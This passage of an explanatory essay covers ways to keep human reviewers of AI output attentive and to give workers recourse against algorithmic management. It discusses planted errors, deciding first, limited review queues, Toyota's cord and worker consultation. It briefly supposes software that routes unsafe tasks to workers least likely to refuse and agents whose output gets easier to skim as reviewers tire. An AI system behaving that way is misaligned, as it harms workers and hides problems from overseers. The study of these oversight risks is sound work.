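| Rotate between tasks, or between working with and without AI | Fading attention | Tested in a flight simulator |
| Plant known errors | Fading attention | Tested as a way to measure attention, less so as a way to restore it |
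| Drop output targets for reviewers and reward careful review | Weak incentives | Mainly economic models |
| Practise the task without AI | Lost skill | Mainly research on how people lose skills |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | Rubber-stamping | New proposal, untested |
| Track whether an agent's writing gets easier to skim as its reviewer tires | Agents adapting to tired reviewers | New proposal, untested |

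### Deciding before you look

The Greek teachers saw a mark of 5 before working out their own. If they had entered a mark first, many would presumably have counted four right answers, put down 8, and only then seen the 5. Entering a mark first also leaves a record of where the person and the AI disagreed, which somebody can study later.

In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that made people think before relying on an AI, including one in which people made their own decision first. As a group, people were less likely to accept the AI's wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown its explanations. However, they tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

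The main drawback is that the person has to do the work. Ana can't plan 1,400 picks by hand before opening the AI's plan, because that would take all morning. But she can spend two minutes writing down what could go wrong today, such as the dark aisle and the paint tins, and then check the plan for those problems. This won't help with problems she didn't think of.

Deciding first could also backfire. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' study erred mostly by trusting their own findings too much, and people who have already committed to an answer may be even slower to drop it. Deciding first probably works better in jobs where people give in to the AI too easily than in jobs where they overrule it too often.

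### Errors planted on purpose

Airport security has used planted errors for years. Software inserts a picture of a gun into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and after responding, the screener learns that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in an AI's output in the same way, and giving a reviewer who misses them a break, a different task or more training.

Planting errors gives reviewers something to find when a good AI leaves almost nothing. The reviewer in the earlier example, who spends $1 worth of effort on each inspection and gains $50 from each catch, stops checking once fewer than 2.5% of items contain errors. If the AI makes errors on 0.1% of invoices, the company can plant errors in 25 of every 1,000, which raises the error rate to about 2.6%. Checking is then worth the reviewer's effort again, provided the company rewards her equally for catching planted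 and real errors.

Planted errors also let the company estimate how many real errors it is missing. If it plants 250 errors among 10,000 invoices and the reviewer finds 200, she is catching 80% of them. If she also finds eight real errors, there were probably about ten, and she missed two. This estimate is rough, and it will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. For example, a fake invoice from a supplier called "Test Ltd" is easier to catch than one made by a competent fraudster.

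The direct cost is modest, at $250 worth of effort for the extra inspections plus the time to invent convincing mistakes. The company must also remove every planted error afterwards, or it will pay a fake invoice.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that planted errors can reveal inattention, but not that people who expect such tests stay attentive for months.

### Time to review, and fewer things to review

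Even a skilled and willing reviewer can have too much to read. A radiologist with 100 scans in an eight-hour day has almost five minutes for each, but with 400 she has 72 seconds. Reserving time for review means limiting her queue, because otherwise she will skim to keep up.

For similar reasons, Mitchell and colleagues would remove output targets that discourage scrutiny. They also want a reviewer who doesn't benefit from approving the work. Ana doesn't fit that rule well, because she benefits when her shift starts on time. A reviewer from another department would be under less pressure to accept the plan, but wouldn't know about the electrician in aisle 9.

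A manager can check whether reviewers use their time by tracking how long they take and how often they disagree with the AI. If Ana's reviews shrink from ten minutes to two, the plans may have improved or she may have stopped reading them, and planting an error would help the manager tell which. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tracking is workplace surveillance and that a company could reuse the data to judge performance. If it did, Ana would have a reason to leave plans open without reading them so that her reviews looked longer.

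Another option is to give people fewer cases to review instead of more time. Agarwal and colleagues used their first group of fact-checkers to predict how accurate different ways of dividing the work between people and AI would be. In the division predicted to be most accurate, people judged only the statements that the AI gave a 33% to 69% probability of being true, and the AI decided the rest.

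| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| People, with one of three signals from the AI, like a traffic light | 73.2% |
| People, with the AI's full estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, without its estimate | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident; otherwise people, with its estimate | 75.1% |

They then tested all five policies on new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy. The results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked best, and showing people the AI's estimate on the remaining cases made no clear difference.

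A company could hide the AI's estimate on uncertain cases so that reviewers have to form their own view. This could keep them in practice with very little loss of accuracy. However, the people studied were amateurs working with a 2024 model. With a leading model from mid-2026, the predicted benefit of involving people at all is negligible.

If people see only the cases the AI is unsure about, nobody catches its confident mistakes, which is a serious drawback. An AI that is 95% sure of each of 10,000 answers, and right to be that sure, still gets about 500 wrong. A company that uses this method should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident cases, especially where a single mistake can be very expensive.

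### Turns without the tool

People's attention to automated work may recover if they occasionally do the work themselves. In a 1996 flight simulator experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants watch an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Some took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back. Afterwards, they noticed more of the automation's failures than people who had only watched. This suggests that rotation could help, though the result may not carry over to someone who spends a year approving an agent's code.

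A break is easier to arrange, but it works only if tiredness is the problem. If Anthropic's testers grew careless because dozens of harmless requests had reassured them, a break would not have made them more careful.

Regular practice without AI is meant to preserve skill over a longer period. Suppose Ana plans one shift in ten by hand, which takes her two hours instead of the ten minutes she needs to check the AI's plan. Over a fortnight of ten shifts, planning takes her 210 minutes instead of 100, which is less than two extra hours. The practice also gives her a plan of her own to compare with the AI's, and her staff don't have to follow hers if it is worse.

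Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors keep working when a reviewer's judgement is already poor, because she doesn't have to notice that she needs them. Training people to recognise their own tiredness doesn't have this advantage.

### The cord on Toyota's line

None of this helps Ben much. The best-known remedy for someone in his position is the cord that runs along a Toyota assembly line, which predates AI in warehouses. A worker who sees a fault, or who can't finish a step in time, pulls the cord. A lit board shows which station needs help, and a team leader comes over. The line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the station. Some plants have replaced the cord with buttons.

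The worker doesn't need to prove that she is right before she pulls the cord. A person with authority comes while the fault is still visible, and the delay counts against the line, so managers will want to find the cause. When Ben presses "missing", nobody comes, and the delay counts against him.

A scanner could have a similar button that stops Ben's countdown, holds back other items from the same shelf and calls a supervisor. If each of 200 pickers pressed it once a shift and each visit took three minutes, the visits would total ten hours, more than one supervisor's shift. Many of the calls would be about the same aisle, so the actual total should be lower. This is harder to arrange for couriers, because a team leader can't walk over to a courier stuck at a closed bridge. The platform would need to staff a phone line with people who can change the route.

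Toyota's record shows that a company can let workers stop production by pulling a cord and still be very efficient. It doesn't show how much of that efficiency is due to the cord, because Toyota also gives team leaders small groups and time to help them. A warehouse that installed a stop button but made pickers justify every press at the end of the shift would probably get few presses.

### Pace, reasons, appeals and logs

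A lower target also gives directed workers time to speak up. If Carla's falls from 300 items an hour to 270, she gains six minutes an hour, just enough to report six wrong instructions in full. But the company loses up to 30 items an hour from her, even when she has nothing to report. Crediting her for the time she spends on reports reduces output less, because the credit applies only when she finds a problem.

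The case for limiting pace therefore rests more on health than on catching errors. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The monitoring may not be the cause, since firms that monitor heavily may also have harder jobs.

Giving workers the reasons for their assignments helps them correct a system's factual errors. If Ben's scanner showed "nearest picker, aisle open", he would know at once that "open" was wrong. The message "selected for efficiency" would give him nothing specific to correct. But reasons can also help people game the system. Once pickers learn that the nearest person gets the heavy items, some will stand further away.

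Appeals are for errors that have already harmed someone. They need reviewers who can overturn a decision, have time to look at evidence from outside the company's records, and don't report to the manager whose decision they are reviewing. Even if 100 couriers win the same appeal, the platform may still have the faulty rule that led to the decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano would address this by requiring employers to suspend harmful systems as well as provide independent review.

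Override logs can reveal a recurring problem earlier if someone reads them and sorts them sensibly. For example, sorting by worker may show only that one worker refused three items this morning, while sorting by place shows that 11 people refused items from aisle 9. The closest thing to a test of this is Sun and colleagues' experiment with packers at Alibaba, but software analyzed the log there, and it couldn't identify why packers had chosen a bigger box.

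### Asking workers about the design

All these remedies work better if the company knows what goes wrong on the shop floor before it chooses the settings. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes an OECD experiment in which workers from three German manufacturing firms took part in a laboratory simulation of an algorithmic management system. The researchers altered the system to affect both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and representatives of the works council, a committee that employees elect, discussed how it should operate. The researchers found that such consultations can lead to an agreed design that participants judge to keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

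Aloisi and De Stefano describe the result more strongly than Milanez does, writing that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Agreement that a design will keep the gains is weaker evidence than months of production figures showing that it has, and people who have just negotiated a compromise may be inclined to think well of it. Three firms are also too few to show how often such talks succeed. Milanez calls for studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

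German firms are unusually well suited to trying this. According to Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, many agreements with works councils ban the collection of individual performance data, and companies must pay for an expert to advise the council on AI. Ben's scanner probably couldn't operate in its present form under such a ban. A manager who needs the council's agreement also has a strong reason to listen, while most warehouse managers elsewhere don't need anyone's agreement.

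In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms claimed to consult workers about these tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* objects that the consultations were mainly with managers. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD, so it has an interest in making this objection, but the objection is fair because a manager in an office may never have seen the tape across the aisle. TUAC also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. This is plausible, though Nordic workplaces differ from others in many ways. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* describes workers' say in how firms adopt AI as "largely unstudied".

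### Combining managers with algorithms

Some platforms have started to bring back human managers to work alongside their software. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this at Meituan, China's leading food delivery platform, in *Balancing the Bosses*. They found that managers made up for the algorithm's opacity and inflexibility, while the algorithm reduced managers' bias and handled decisions in real time. For instance, a manager can explain a confusing penalty to a courier, and the algorithm can stop that manager from giving his friends all the short trips.

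The combination didn't benefit everyone equally, and Huang and colleagues found that power imbalances and rigid algorithms could undermine it. A courier whose manager likes him may get his penalty explained and removed, as happened with some of the Amazon workers who had to account for idle time. If the software doesn't let the manager change a delivery time, he can only sympathise. This is a single case study, so it shows more about how the two forms of control interact than about how much difference the managers made.

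A survey of 464 Indian gig workers seems to offer more precise evidence. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025) asked delivery workers and drivers about supportive management, such as training, fair pay and useful feedback. It also asked how tightly an algorithm controlled their work, whether they felt a bond of trust and loyalty with the platform, and how well they performed. The researchers then estimated how strongly support was linked to performance through that bond.

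| How tightly the algorithm controlled the work | Strength of the link |
|---|---|
| Loosely (lowest quarter) | 0.088 |
| Moderately (middle half) | 0.041 |
| Tightly (highest quarter) | 0.092 |

The link was about half as strong in the middle as at either end. Arunkumar and colleagues call this the "murky middle", where control is strong enough to get in the way but too hard to interpret for workers to respond well. They argue that clear rules make strict control workable at the top end. They advise platforms to publish their performance measures in plain language, announce rule changes, and say how soon a person will answer an appeal.

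The survey doesn't establish this advice, though it is sensible. The researchers acknowledge that their questions measured how intense the control was and hardly touched on how clear it was. The answers don't show whether workers under moderate control found the rules confusing, or whether those under the most intense control found them clear. The dip also depends on the method, since it disappeared when the researchers used a simpler, linear model for part of the calculation.

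A more general problem with asking people everything at once is that their mood can affect all their answers and make unrelated things look linked. A courier who has had a good month may rate the platform's support, his loyalty and his own performance highly, even if the support did nothing for his performance. Another who is about to quit may rate all three low. The researchers calculated that a hidden influence would have to be nearly twice as strong as any they had measured to erase their average result, but a person's general mood could well be that strong. To find out whether clear rules help, a platform could introduce them for some randomly chosen couriers and compare their completed deliveries and successful appeals with everyone else's.

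### A warehouse where the picker can say no

Several of these remedies work together in Ben's warehouse. The software still calculates short routes, which it does well, and people again make some of the decisions that depend on what they can see.

1. The scanner shows Ben his next 12 items in a suggested order, with the time each lorry leaves. That is about 11 minutes of work.
2. He can reorder the items freely, as long as they make their lorries.
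3. He can refuse an item by pressing "blocked", "unsafe", "too heavy" or "other". The clock stops while he does so, and his score doesn't change.
4. If he presses "blocked" or "unsafe", the software stops sending anyone to that shelf for ten minutes and alerts the supervisor.
5. The supervisor sees refusals grouped by place and reason, without names. She can close the aisle, send someone to fix the problem or reopen the shelf.

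On the morning the lights are off, Ben presses "blocked" at the first shelf in aisle 9. The supervisor walks over, sees the tape and closes the whole aisle. Nobody has to falsely record an item as "missing", and the next picker doesn't go into the aisle.

The supervisor's workload looks manageable if refusals are grouped. At 55 seconds an item, 200 pickers handle about 13,000 items an hour. If they refuse 1%, she gets about 130 refusals an hour, and reading them at a minute each would take more than two hours. If grouping reduces them to 15 problems that take two minutes each, she needs 30 minutes.

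Some evidence suggests that a supervisor's local knowledge can improve on an algorithm's assignments. Kirchmaier (2026), in *Working from Home*, studied a workplace where an algorithm assigns tasks and staff alternate between home and the office. Working from home raised productivity by 8%, and by 18% when supervisors matched tasks to where people were working. Matching tasks to locations is a different decision from closing an aisle, and the study measured output rather than errors. But the finding is consistent with the result from Peru's environmental agency, where analysts finished fewer cases when an algorithm replaced managers who knew them.

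Under this design, some pickers might refuse heavy items just because of their weight and leave them to colleagues. The supervisor would need to see names to catch this, but some pickers will stop refusing if they know she can look up their refusals. A reasonable compromise might be to reveal a name only when, over several weeks, someone keeps refusing an item that most colleagues accept. That would still discourage a picker with a bad back, who has a good reason to refuse more often than others.

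The supervisor may also have the wrong incentives. If her manager judges her on whether the five o'clock lorry leaves full, she has a reason to reopen the aisle without walking over to look. The pickers' refusals would then be recorded but have no effect. To catch this, her manager could count how often she reopens a shelf that pickers immediately refuse again.

Software that learns from refusals could start sending unsafe tasks to the people least likely to refuse them. If Ben refuses badly stacked pallets and a new colleague on a temporary contract never does, the software might send those pallets to her. The log would then show fewer refusals, even though the pallets were still badly stacked. The company can prevent this by letting the software learn about shelves and items but not about who is likely to object.

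A log with no refusals is hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing is wrong or that everyone is afraid to refuse. The supervisor could check by occasionally planting an error, such as having the software ask for an item from a shelf number that doesn't exist. If the pickers refuse the request, the button works and people are willing to press it. If they mark the item "missing" instead, they are still protecting their rate.

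Finally, pickers can report only the errors they run into, so someone like Ana would still have to review the whole plan. She would need enough time to read it and some reason to think she might find a mistake.
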